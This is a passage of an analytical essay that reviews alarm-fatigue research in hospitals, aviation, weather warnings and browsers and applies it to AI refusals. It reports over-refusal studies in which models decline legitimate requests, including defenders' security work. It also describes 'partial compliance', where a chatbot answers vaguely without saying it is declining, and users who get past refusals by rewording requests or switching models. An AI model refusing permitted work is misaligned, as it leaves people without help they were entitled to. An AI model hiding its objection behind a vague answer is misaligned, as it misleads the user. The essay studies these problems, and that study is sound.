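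These experiments were short sessions with paid students who knew exactly how reliable the alarms were. A receptionist has to guess how reliable an AI's refusals are, and may need minutes to check one. Still, the difference between the first two experiments suggests that people are less likely to ignore a refusal with a reason they can check quickly, such as "this date would make the record false", than a bare "no".

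Roden (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, found much the same tolerance for false alarms among 51 people who classified simulated security alerts as attacks or harmless activity. In one group, 50% of the alerts were false, and in the other, 96% were. The second group was slower and mislabelled more harmless alerts relative to the attacks it found. But it caught nearly all the real attacks, while the first group caught about 90%. The comparison is shaky because each person in the second group saw very few attacks. Judging alerts was also the whole task, so participants had no other work that would give them a reason to skip alerts. The result might therefore apply to security analysts, but not to someone like a receptionist, who has other work to do.

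Missed problems affect people differently from false alarms. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is trusting that all is well when it doesn't. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe tested student pilots who kept a cursor on target while watching for other aircraft. When the alert system produced four false alerts for every miss, the pilots complied with it less but did better at the cursor task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that some extra false alerts are worth having because of the harm misses do. Manzey and colleagues found that people are especially sensitive to misses. In their second experiment, when green lights were correct 93% of the time instead of 98%, students checked about 40% of them instead of almost none. Similarly, if an AI system sometimes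 helps with bad requests, its agreement to help may be less useful as a second opinion.

### Alarms at the bedside

Hospital monitors are the standard example of alarm fatigue. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded all 2,558,760 alarms for 461 adults in five intensive care units over 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but the audible ones came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists examined 12,671 of the heart rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% to be false. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

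These numbers show how little a typical alarm reveals, but they don't measure how nurses respond. Paine and colleagues (2016) looked for research on that question in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*. They found that the share of alarms that called for action ranged from under 1% to 36% across hospital settings, but only two studies had tested whether nurses exposed to more alarms responded more slowly.

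One of the two, by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, covered an adult ward. Nurses took about 58 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, compared with 45 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. But the researchers found no link between response time and the number of *false* alarms. If nurses were discounting unreliable alarms, the number of false ones should have mattered most. Slower responses to patients with more alarms overall fit overload or habituation better.

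The other was a video study at a children's hospital. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients and logged 5,070 alarms. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 12.9% in intensive care and 1.0% on the general ward needed action. They also measured how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. In intensive care, the modelled response time was 2.8 minutes if the patient had set off fewer than 30 needless alarms in the previous two hours, 5.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On the ward, the times for the same three ranges were 7.7, 11.5 and 15.6 minutes.

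This result fits all three explanations, so it is weaker evidence of alarm fatigue than it looks. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 needless alarms in two hours hears the same alarms repeatedly, has good reason to expect the next one to be needless too, and may also have to spend more time on that patient. The sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were.

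The same team later ran a larger study that could make such adjustments, with 38 nurses and 100 patients on one unit. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action. This time, the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response times. Several other things did:

- Nurses with a single patient responded in 3.5 minutes, and those with more than two patients in 10.6 minutes.
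- If one of the patient's earlier alarms had needed intervention, nurses responded in 5.5 minutes instead of 10.7.
- Alarms for lethal heart rhythms brought a nurse in 1.2 minutes, against 10.4 for other alarms.

HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* adds that response times grew by 15% with every hour of the shift.

The effect of having more patients suggests overload. The other two comparisons in the list suggest that nurses discount alarms fairly skillfully, using the type of alarm and the patient's history to judge how likely it is to be serious. Bonafide and colleagues offer a similar explanation. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, nurses responded to the alarms that needed action in under a minute on average, even though their average response to all alarms was slow. But only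 50 alarms needed action, so the study could easily have missed a rare but fatal delay.

The 2017 result is also consistent with slower changes. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes and the rest in 8.8. The experienced nurses may have become slower to respond after years of needless alarms, or they may have become better at judging which alarms could wait. The study can't show which explanation is right, and a two-hour window is too short to measure effects that build up over a career.

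The survey evidence is also inconclusive. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital and found no significant difference in self-reported alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. With so few nurses, the survey could have missed a moderate effect.

### Air traffic and tornadoes

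Air traffic controllers are the clearest case of experts who kept responding to true alerts despite many false ones. In the United States, software warns controllers when two aircraft seem likely to come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, analysed 495 of these alerts for aircraft flying between airports. They found that 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%. Control centres with more false alerts had more alerts that nobody acted on, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded to them late. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came.

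Controllers can see the traffic themselves, so they can judge an alert almost as soon as it appears. They were in much the same position as the students in Manzey and colleagues' study who could look up a container's data. The finding is evidence against the idea that false alerts always make people less responsive, and it fits selective discounting well. It doesn't show that controllers would cope with any rate of false alerts, because more than half of these alerts were true. That makes them slightly more reliable than the clinic assistant's refusals at a mistaken-refusal rate of 0.5%, and far more reliable than most bedside alarms.

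Most people who receive a tornado warning are much less able to check it. Studies conflict on whether false warnings do harm. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false, as would be expected if false alarms led people to discount later warnings. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed residents of southeastern states and found that a county's false alarm rate did not predict whether people said they would take shelter.

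The surveys may also explain the conflict. Residents' beliefs about how often warnings were false bore little relation to the actual rate in their county, and people can only discount a source based on what they believe about it. Unlike the surveys, which depend on what people say they do, the casualty figures record what happened in real storms. But areas with many false warnings may differ from others in ways the statistics don't capture. The evidence for discounting is therefore much weaker here than in the laboratory, where researchers told participants the true rate.

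### Browser warnings

Browser warnings resemble AI refusals more closely than alarms do, because they stand between users and something they have asked for. Users can usually click through a warning, much as they can take a refused request elsewhere, though clicking through takes less effort.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fake sites, and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past SSL warnings much more often, a third of the time in Firefox and 70.2% of the time in Chrome. An SSL warning appears when the browser can't confirm that its connection to a site is secure. This can mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection, but the site's owner may just have forgotten to renew a certificate.

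Akhawe and Felt thought the 70% click-through rate could mean either that users were ignoring valid warnings or that the browser was showing too many invalid ones, perhaps causing fatigue. The rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations. But users stopped at three quarters or more of the warnings about malicious sites, which they would not have done if years of browsing had taught them to click through everything.

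A warning's design also affects whether people heed it. Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to steer users towards the safe choice, and the share who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. Discounting can't easily explain the rise, because the new design did not make the warnings more accurate. The new appearance might have counteracted habituation, but a less prominent button for continuing would also have raised the figure among people who had never seen a warning before.

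People also weigh a warning against what they already know about the site. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that Chrome users clicked through about a fifth of malware warnings on average. Users consistently heeded warnings about sites they had not visited before, but were less predictable when they knew the site. Relying on past experience can be dangerous, since an attacker can infect a site that used to be safe.

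Reeder and colleagues (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users why they had heeded or ignored a real warning, right after it appeared. The reasons varied with the situation, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. This suggests that people were judging the warnings, sometimes wrongly, rather than dismissing them automatically. But people cannot easily report their own habituation. Someone who clicks without reading may still give a sensible reason when surveyed.

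Weinberger and Felt argue in *A Week to Remember* that if a user believes a browser warning is a false alarm, repeating it damages trust in the browser and adds no security. But if the browser never repeats the warning, one bad decision becomes permanent. They tested six rules for how long a browser should remember a user's decision to continue, and Chrome adopted one that remembers it for a week.

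### Does habituation spread?

The best evidence for habituation comes from studies that measured attention directly. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Anderson and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people who saw security warnings repeatedly over five days. Their attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days, but it fell much less when the warnings' appearance kept changing. In a three-week field experiment in the same paper, people heeded warnings about phone app permissions less and less over time, but the decline was smaller for those whose warnings varied in appearance.

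Discounting could explain some of the decline in the field, because users may have learned that installing an app rarely led to visible harm. It can't easily explain why changing the look of a warning helped, since a new colour or layout gives users no information about whether the warning is right. Habituation therefore seems real, even though it explains little of the behaviour in the alarm experiments. Students in those experiments had money at stake and the alarm signalled that a decision was due, whereas a permission warning interrupts someone who only wants to install an app.

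Habituation is more troubling if it spreads from harmless messages to serious ones. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Anderson and colleagues found that people who had grown used to a frequent, unimportant notification paid less attention to a security warning they had never seen before. The effect was stronger when the notification and the warning looked alike and people dismissed them in the same way. This supports Cranor's concern about the effect of minor warnings on severe ones.

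If habituation spreads in the same way among AI messages, counting only mistaken refusals would understate the problem. The clinic's assistant might end every answer about medication with a reminder to consult a doctor and open every refusal with the same apology. Even if the reminders were accurate and the refusals justified, staff could learn to skip any paragraph that begins in that tone, including the one about the backdated note.

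## What do overridden drug alerts in hospitals show?

Drug alerts are the closest thing in a hospital to an AI's objection. Unlike bedside monitors, which report on the patient, they respond to a clinician's request to the software and warn that it may be a mistake. Researchers have also reviewed thousands of dismissed alerts to judge whether clinicians were right to dismiss them.

When a doctor enters a drug and a dose, the software uses rules to check them against the patient's record, including current medicines, allergies, age and recent kidney function tests. If the new drug interacts badly with one the patient already takes, an alert appears before the order goes through. According to Davis (2005), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems*, the doctor can then proceed, revise the order, stop it, or order laboratory tests. Proceeding is an override, and for most alerts it only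 requires the doctor to acknowledge the message or pick a reason from a list, such as "will monitor". Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that many of the listed reasons amount to a claim that the alert was inaccurate.

A doctor who cancels an order when an alert appears may enter the same order again later, so counting only the first response can mistake an override for a heeded alert. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that many physicians re-entered cancelled orders, and therefore counted an identical order for the same patient within 48 hours as an override.

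### How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Over three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at another large teaching hospital overrode even most alerts in the "very severe" class (88.2% of 38,409).

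These figures look less alarming after a review of patients' charts. At the 793-bed hospital, reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides of the "very severe" alerts recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. About half of those alerts concerned the same combination of two kinds of anti-clotting drug.

Many false alerts have mundane causes. In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, doctors got warnings about giving two anti-clotting drugs together when they were switching a patient from one to the other. The software still treated the first drug as active. Doctors also overrode 99 allergy alerts about paracetamol (acetaminophen). Only ten involved a recorded allergy to paracetamol alone. The rest came from allergies to products that combined it with something else, such as the opioid oxycodone.

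Clinicians in those units overrode 88.5% of alerts. Two pharmacists independently assessed 2,448 of the overrides, settled their disagreements by discussion, and judged 81.6% appropriate. If the clinicians had obeyed all 2,448 alerts, they would have changed about 2,000 sound orders to fix 450 bad ones.

They also still distinguished between types of alert, overriding 97.1% of alerts about kidney function but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. The pharmacists approved 87.5% of the kidney overrides they examined but only 14.3% of the overrides involving older patients, though there were just 21 of the latter. A low override rate doesn't mean the overrides were good ones, because when nearly every alert of some type is right, the few people who ignore one will usually be wrong.

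Estimates of how many overrides are appropriate vary so much that a single figure means little. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, the share of interaction alert overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Some of this spread must come from differences between hospitals' alerts, but some comes from the reviewers. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary care clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. Another study in the review covered outpatient prescribing over the same three years and judged 12% of overrides appropriate. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but each team wrote its own criteria.

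### What wrong overrides cost

In the Boston intensive care units, reviewers found 16.5 possible or definite drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an injury were about six times as high when the override was inappropriate. In the worst case, a patient whose heart reading was already abnormal received another drug despite an alert, had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers thought the override might have contributed.

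Most of the evidence is less dramatic. The reviewers identified 56 injuries but called 52 of them only possible, and they counted some abnormal heart readings as injuries in themselves. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises an earlier study of intensive care, which covered more than 47,000 overrides and identified just seven adverse drug events. These events were more likely after mistaken overrides. Five of the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* looked at injuries, and all five reported more of them after inappropriate overrides.

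So most overrides can be right while the rest cause real harm. Suppose clinicians override 800 of 1,000 alerts and are right 640 times. The 160 wrong overrides can't be identified from the log. If the patients receive the drugs and the intensive-care rate applies, a possible or definite injury will follow about 26 of those 160. A clinician who wrongly dismisses an alert will see no ill effect about five times in six, much as the clinic's staff seldom see the harm from working around a justified refusal.

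Harm from drug interactions in general is rarer still. In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, Baysari, Li and colleagues had pharmacists review more than 2,000 patient charts at five Australian hospitals. Of the 37,229 potential interactions the pharmacists found, 200 harmed the patient, so a system that fired on every one would warn of actual harm about once in 186 alerts. Two of the hospitals introduced new record systems with interaction alerts, and three introduced them without. The alerts did not significantly change harm or the number of clinically relevant interactions.

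Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, combined eight controlled studies with 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts roughly doubled the odds that clinicians changed their prescribing, but did not significantly reduce the injuries they were meant to prevent. The result is compatible with anything from a 44% cut in the odds of injury to a 34% increase, so it does not rule out a useful benefit. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, is more favourable. Almost all of the studies reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patient outcomes reported improvements. The review covers a wider range of alerts, and some of its most convincing evidence is for alerts about doses for patients with kidney disease.

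Fatigue may not explain the disappointing results for interaction alerts. If only one warning in 186 concerns an interaction that will hurt somebody, reading every warning carefully won't prevent much harm.

### Do clinicians respond less as alerts pile up?

The override rates above don't show whether clinicians' responses got worse over time. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for such a decline in three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. They received 1,266,325 reminders, such as prompts to offer a flu vaccine, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician saw more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. The clinicians accepted about one reminder in five and almost none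 of the drug alerts.

The study compared two explanations, overload and "desensitization", which is close to habituation. If overload were the cause, clinicians with more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts should accept a smaller share of their alerts. Under desensitization, the response to a new alert should be best early on and then decline.

For reminders, the results partly supported overload:

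- Each extra reminder per visit went with a 30% lower acceptance rate. This is a relative drop, so a clinician who would otherwise accept 20% of reminders would accept 14%.
- Each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats went with a 10% lower rate, for instance 18% instead of 20%. A repeat was a reminder that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.
- The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference.

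Most of the 30% drop could come from clinicians having time for only a fixed number of reminders. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If that clinician always acted on the same number, a rise to 4.2 would by itself cut the acceptance rate by 24%. If the 30% estimate is right, the number of reminders accepted per visit falls by only about 8%. This would still matter if the extra reminders were trivial, because clinicians would spend time on some of them instead of on important ones.

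The design also can't establish that extra reminders caused the drop, because nobody assigned clinicians to receive more or fewer of them. Ignoring reminders could itself lead to more reminders and more repeats, since a doctor who ignores one about an overdue test will probably see it again at the next visit. Differences between patients could also explain the drop. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for how many conditions patients had, but they had no data on time pressure or interruptions. Clinicians who received more *drug alerts* per visit accepted a larger share of their reminders, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if overload caused the drop and suggests that the analysis was missing something.

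A lower acceptance rate isn't necessarily worse. The researchers had more than a million alerts, too many to check which overrides were appropriate, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it. The difference may be due to habit, but a doctor who had a good reason to decline a test the first time will often still have that reason when the reminder repeats.

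The lack of a workload effect also doesn't rule out an effect of being rushed, because workload was measured in patients and visits per year. A full-time doctor with calm appointments can see more patients in a year than a part-time doctor who is always rushed. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that nurses looking after several patients at once took longer to answer alarms.

The test of desensitization was weak because only six new reminders had enough data, covering 46 clinicians. For five of them, acceptance did not peak early and then fall. It did for the sixth, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, but Ancker and colleagues suspect this was because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. These clinicians were also already seeing thousands of reminders a year. If habituation spreads from familiar messages to new ones, they may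 have ignored a new reminder from its first day, leaving no decline to observe. Drug alerts were an even weaker test because their acceptance rate was already below 1% and could hardly fall further.

Other studies did find declines. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised study of alerts that prompted doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes two medical centres where overrides of allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. The rise is small, and staff and software presumably also changed over those nine years. After the Boston hospital replaced its own alert software with a commercial product in 2015, alerts increased about fivefold and clinicians began to override some types more often. The new alerts were also less accurate,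 so the extra overrides could as easily reflect reasonable discounting as overload.

Overrides of kidney alerts are more worrying. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, the 40 prescribers who triggered more than 20 such alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, while the other 544 overrode an average of 70%. Reviewers found only 29.4% of a sample of overrides appropriate, so prescribers were mostly dismissing alerts that were right. It is hard to blame this on the number of alerts, because prescribers at this hospital received an average of about 115 alerts of all kinds over the three years, a tiny fraction of what Ancker and colleagues' clinicians saw. It seems at least as likely that prescribers misjudged the danger to the kidneys.

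In a small review of patient charts cited by Ancker and colleagues, experts identified inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts, and the only factor that predicted them was how many non-critical alerts the clinician had received at the same time. This finding comes closest to the worry about refusals, because poor alerts do seem to have led clinicians to ignore good ones, but within a single moment of prescribing. It doesn't follow that a month of poor alerts would lead them to ignore a good one that appeared by itself.

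For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Many recognised alerts by their title or colour and dismissed them without reading the rest. Some had stopped doing this after making a mistake, but slipped back into the habit when nothing else went wrong. Yet some alerts were useful even when doctors overrode them within seconds, because they prompted a moment's thought. A quick override is therefore weak evidence that a doctor ignored the alert, and quickly moving on from an AI's refusal is probably weak evidence that a user ignored it.

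### A trial of an alert that blocked the order

Ordinary drug alerts let the doctor continue with the order. In 2006, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert that usually blocked it. The alert warned against combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, who led the trial, told Penn Medicine that this was one of very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter, so doctors had more reason to heed this alert than most.

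In the trial, described in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011), researchers randomly divided nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, into two groups. For one group, a pop-up blocked any order that would combine the drugs. It gave the reason and told doctors with an urgent need for the antibiotic to contact the hospital pharmacy. Doctors could also get past the block by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia, but they did so only seven times. For the other group, a pharmacist phoned to warn the doctor, which was the hospital's normal practice.

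The block was far more effective than a phone call from a colleague at producing the desired response, which the researchers defined as the clinician not reordering the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 blocking alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the comparison group when the alert would have fired.

The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients had needed drugs delayed or omitted. One got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient never received it as a preventive treatment. Two others got their warfarin late, by one day and three days. The patients' records showed no injury from these delays, but the alert had fired for only 52 patients, so about one in 13 was affected. The board had originally questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the comparison group, because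 it was so sure the alert would work.

Under the trial's measure, giving up on a drug that the patient urgently needed would count as a desired response, and rightly reordering it within ten minutes would count as a failure. The trial therefore shows that blocking changes doctors' behaviour, but not that they judged the alerts well. The researchers also did not establish how much bleeding the alert prevented, so Strom and Schinnar could not say whether it did more good than harm.

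The share of desired responses was highest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though it was still above the comparison group's when the trial ended. Strom and Schinnar suggest that the alert's effect was starting to wear off. If so, this is the closest medical evidence to refusal fatigue. However, 55 clinicians set off the 194 alerts, an average of about three and a half each, which is very little repetition. The clinicians might instead have learned how to get past the block, or which patients really needed both drugs.

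Blocking alerts have often succeeded elsewhere, but some users evade them, which can make the underlying information less accurate. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports on a Yale review of 32 articles about "hard stops", alerts that the user can't get past alone. Hard stops were more effective than easily dismissed alerts in three of the four studies that compared them. In another study, doctors stopped using a note template that contained a hard stop. In a further study, researchers suspected staff of entering false values to stay below the threshold that would trigger the block. When a hospital made a pain assessment compulsory, many staff took the fastest route through it and left inaccurate, contradictory records.

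### From drug alerts to AI refusals

Most people get fewer refusals than clinicians get drug alerts. Someone who makes ten requests each working day to an assistant that refuses 5% of them will get about 125 refusals a year, while a typical clinician in Ancker and colleagues' study got about 5,000 reminders and alerts a year. Habituation through repetition alone therefore seems less likely with refusals. Discounting depends less on volume, because a few obviously silly refusals may be enough to give an assistant a bad reputation.

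A refusal also blocks the work, as the Pennsylvania alert did, instead of giving a warning and letting the user continue. People are less likely to overlook a refusal because they don't get what they asked for. But a mistaken refusal stops the task, while a mistaken drug warning takes only a click to dismiss, so people have a stronger reason to avoid the next refusal. Blocking should therefore lead people to miss fewer warnings through inattention but more through avoidance. Which effect is larger probably depends on how easily users can get the work done another way. The Pennsylvania doctors generally had to go through a pharmacist, so a second person heard about the problem, which doesn't happen with most AI refusals.

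Another difference is that the person making the request may be the wrongdoer. A doctor is trying to help the patient, and a drug alert may supply a fact the doctor missed. Someone who asks an AI system to help with a fraud already knows what is wrong with the request, so a refusal would be informative only to someone else, such as an employer or a bank. The fraudster will dismiss a justified refusal even if it is the first they have seen. That isn't fatigue, and including such people in a measurement of fatigue would exaggerate the problem.

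Honest users are more likely to lose the benefit of warnings because wrongdoers may lie, so an assistant can't safely take anyone's explanation at face value. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 legitimate requests from students defending computer systems in an official competition. Models from 2024 refused about one in eight. They refused more often when students said they were authorised to do the work, perhaps because attackers make the same claim. Newer models may handle this better, but where the pattern persists, honest people learn that explaining themselves doesn't help, and they may stop giving the context that would make later refusals more accurate. Hospital software avoids much of this problem because doctors' logins identify them as doctors.

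Probably the most damaging difference between drug alerts and AI refusals is that AI users can easily switch to a rival system. A doctor can't normally take a blocked order to another hospital's software, but an AI user can paste a refused request into a different chatbot in seconds. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) sent about 10,000 prompts that were meant to be harmless to a range of older and smaller models. The models refused from about 2% to 62% of them. Someone who switches after a mistaken refusal will often get a good answer, and may come to switch automatically, even after a justified refusal. But the second system might refuse too, which is usually better evidence that the refusal is justified than the same assistant repeating itself.

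Users can also get past an AI refusal by rewording the request, whereas a doctor usually has to change the order or falsify the record to silence a drug alert. Anonto and colleagues found that models sometimes accept one wording of a harmless request and refuse a close paraphrase. A user who gets an answer by replacing one word will reasonably conclude that the word was the problem. If rewording also works on requests that should be refused, those refusals will stop serving as a warning too.

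Rewording a request can also be a way of heeding the refusal, however. If the receptionist responds by asking for a note that is clearly labelled as late, the warning has worked. If the receptionist instead leaves out that the visit was three weeks ago, it has failed. In both cases, the log would contain a refusal followed by a request that succeeded. As with the drug orders that came back within 48 hours, a researcher would have to read the second request to tell whether the warning had worked.

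## How do users react to AI refusals, and does repetition change the reaction?

Most studies of how people react to AI refusals measure how much people dislike them, which reveals little about whether refusals work as warnings. The receptionist might resent the refusal to backdate a note and still label the note as late, while a more even-tempered colleague might ignore every refusal without feeling irritated. People can also avoid refusals by rewording a request, dropping it, taking it to another system or never making it. Avoidance differs from refusal fatigue, in which people stop learning from justified refusals. Someone who drops a bad request after a justified refusal has responded as they should. There is plenty of evidence about dislike, some about avoidance and almost none about fatigue.

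### How much people dislike refusals

On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, users send a prompt, read answers from two models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with no follow-up questions. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand, then used them to train a classifier to label the rest. The classifier was 88% accurate in tests. Pasch distinguished ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morality, from technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as having no access to current prices. Some responses included a caveat of either kind but still attempted the task.

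| Response | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with ethical caveat | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Answer with technical caveat | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

After adjusting for the models involved and for features such as response length, Pasch found that an ethical refusal cut the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21. Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can feel like a judgement of the user, whereas a technical one only admits a limitation. This complicates using refusals as warnings, because a warning has to imply that something is wrong with the request.

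Answers with an ethical caveat did much better than ethical refusals. Raising a concern while still helping seems to lose far less goodwill than refusing, although models may add caveats mainly when requests are milder.

A vote against a refusal doesn't show that the voter ignored it. Someone who wanted a backdated note would probably vote for the model that wrote one, even if the other model's refusal had made them reconsider.

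To get a rough idea of whether voters treated justified and mistaken refusals differently, Pasch ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate, violence and illegal activity. It flagged only 30% of them. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of the time and lost 43%, while refusals of the other prompts won 7% and lost 55%. Pasch concludes that users accept refusals more readily when a request is clearly harmful. But the rival model was probably also more likely to refuse those requests, which would reduce losses even if users were no more accepting. Ties were more common for flagged prompts (45%, compared with 38%), which fits this explanation. The tool is also a poor test of whether a refusal is justified, since it would presumably not flag a request to change the date on a clinical note.

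In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people harmless-looking requests, each with an assigned motive to imagine. A request for classic jokes, for example, might come from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone who wanted to turn the jokes against particular groups. Participants rated a chatbot's reply, producing 3,840 ratings in total. They preferred full compliance whatever the motive, and motive had almost no effect on the ratings overall.

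The replies that fell short of full compliance took four forms: flat refusals, refusals with a reason, refusals that offered related information, and "partial compliance", which gave general information without the specifics. Flat refusals received the worst ratings. Partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did, and the other two forms fell in between.

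Partial compliance may have been popular partly because it hid the refusal. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, with no statement that the chatbot is declining anything. In the clinic, the assistant might answer the request for a backdated note with general remarks about dating medical records. Staff would be less annoyed, but they wouldn't know that the assistant had objected. Because partial compliance reduces dislike by removing the warning, its popularity is no evidence that it would keep people alert to warnings. Declining openly and offering related information preserves the warning, but participants liked that approach less.

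Developers who rely on user satisfaction could also remove the wrong refusals. Participants role-playing a harmful motive reacted more negatively to refusals than those role-playing an innocent one, so the justified refusals were less popular. Some participants may not have stayed in character, but the result makes sense, because a justified refusal blocks something the user really wants and shouldn't have.

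The type of reply strongly affected what participants considered ethically appropriate, even after accounting for the motive. People seem to judge what is acceptable partly by how the chatbot behaves. A refusal might therefore lead someone to reconsider a request, but an answer might also reassure someone whose request was wrong.

Zheng and colleagues showed each participant each type of refusal only once, so that nobody would learn to anticipate the replies. Their results therefore describe first reactions, before any fatigue could develop.

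### Two refusals or four

The most direct evidence on repetition comes from *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, by Nahar, Lee and colleagues. In February 2026 they recruited 599 adults in the United States, almost three quarters of whom used AI tools at least a few times a week. Each participant saw 18 general-knowledge questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the answers in advance, with instructions to make half of them true and half false. The text appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it.

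One group got an answer to every question. For the other four groups, refusals replaced either two or four of the answers. Two of these groups saw only a sentence stating that the AI was unable to answer. The other two also saw a reason, which was either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that the information conflicted. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response as it appeared, from 1 to 5. The average ratings for refusals were:

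| | Two refusals | Four refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Reason given | 1.91 | 1.41 |

Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction by 0.68 points when refusals were rare. When they were more frequent, the gain was only 0.18 points and not statistically significant.

Repetition seems to have made no difference to ratings of refusals without a reason, but those ratings were already close to the minimum of 1 and had little room to fall. People were less dissatisfied with explained refusals to begin with, and these scored half a point lower in the group that saw four.

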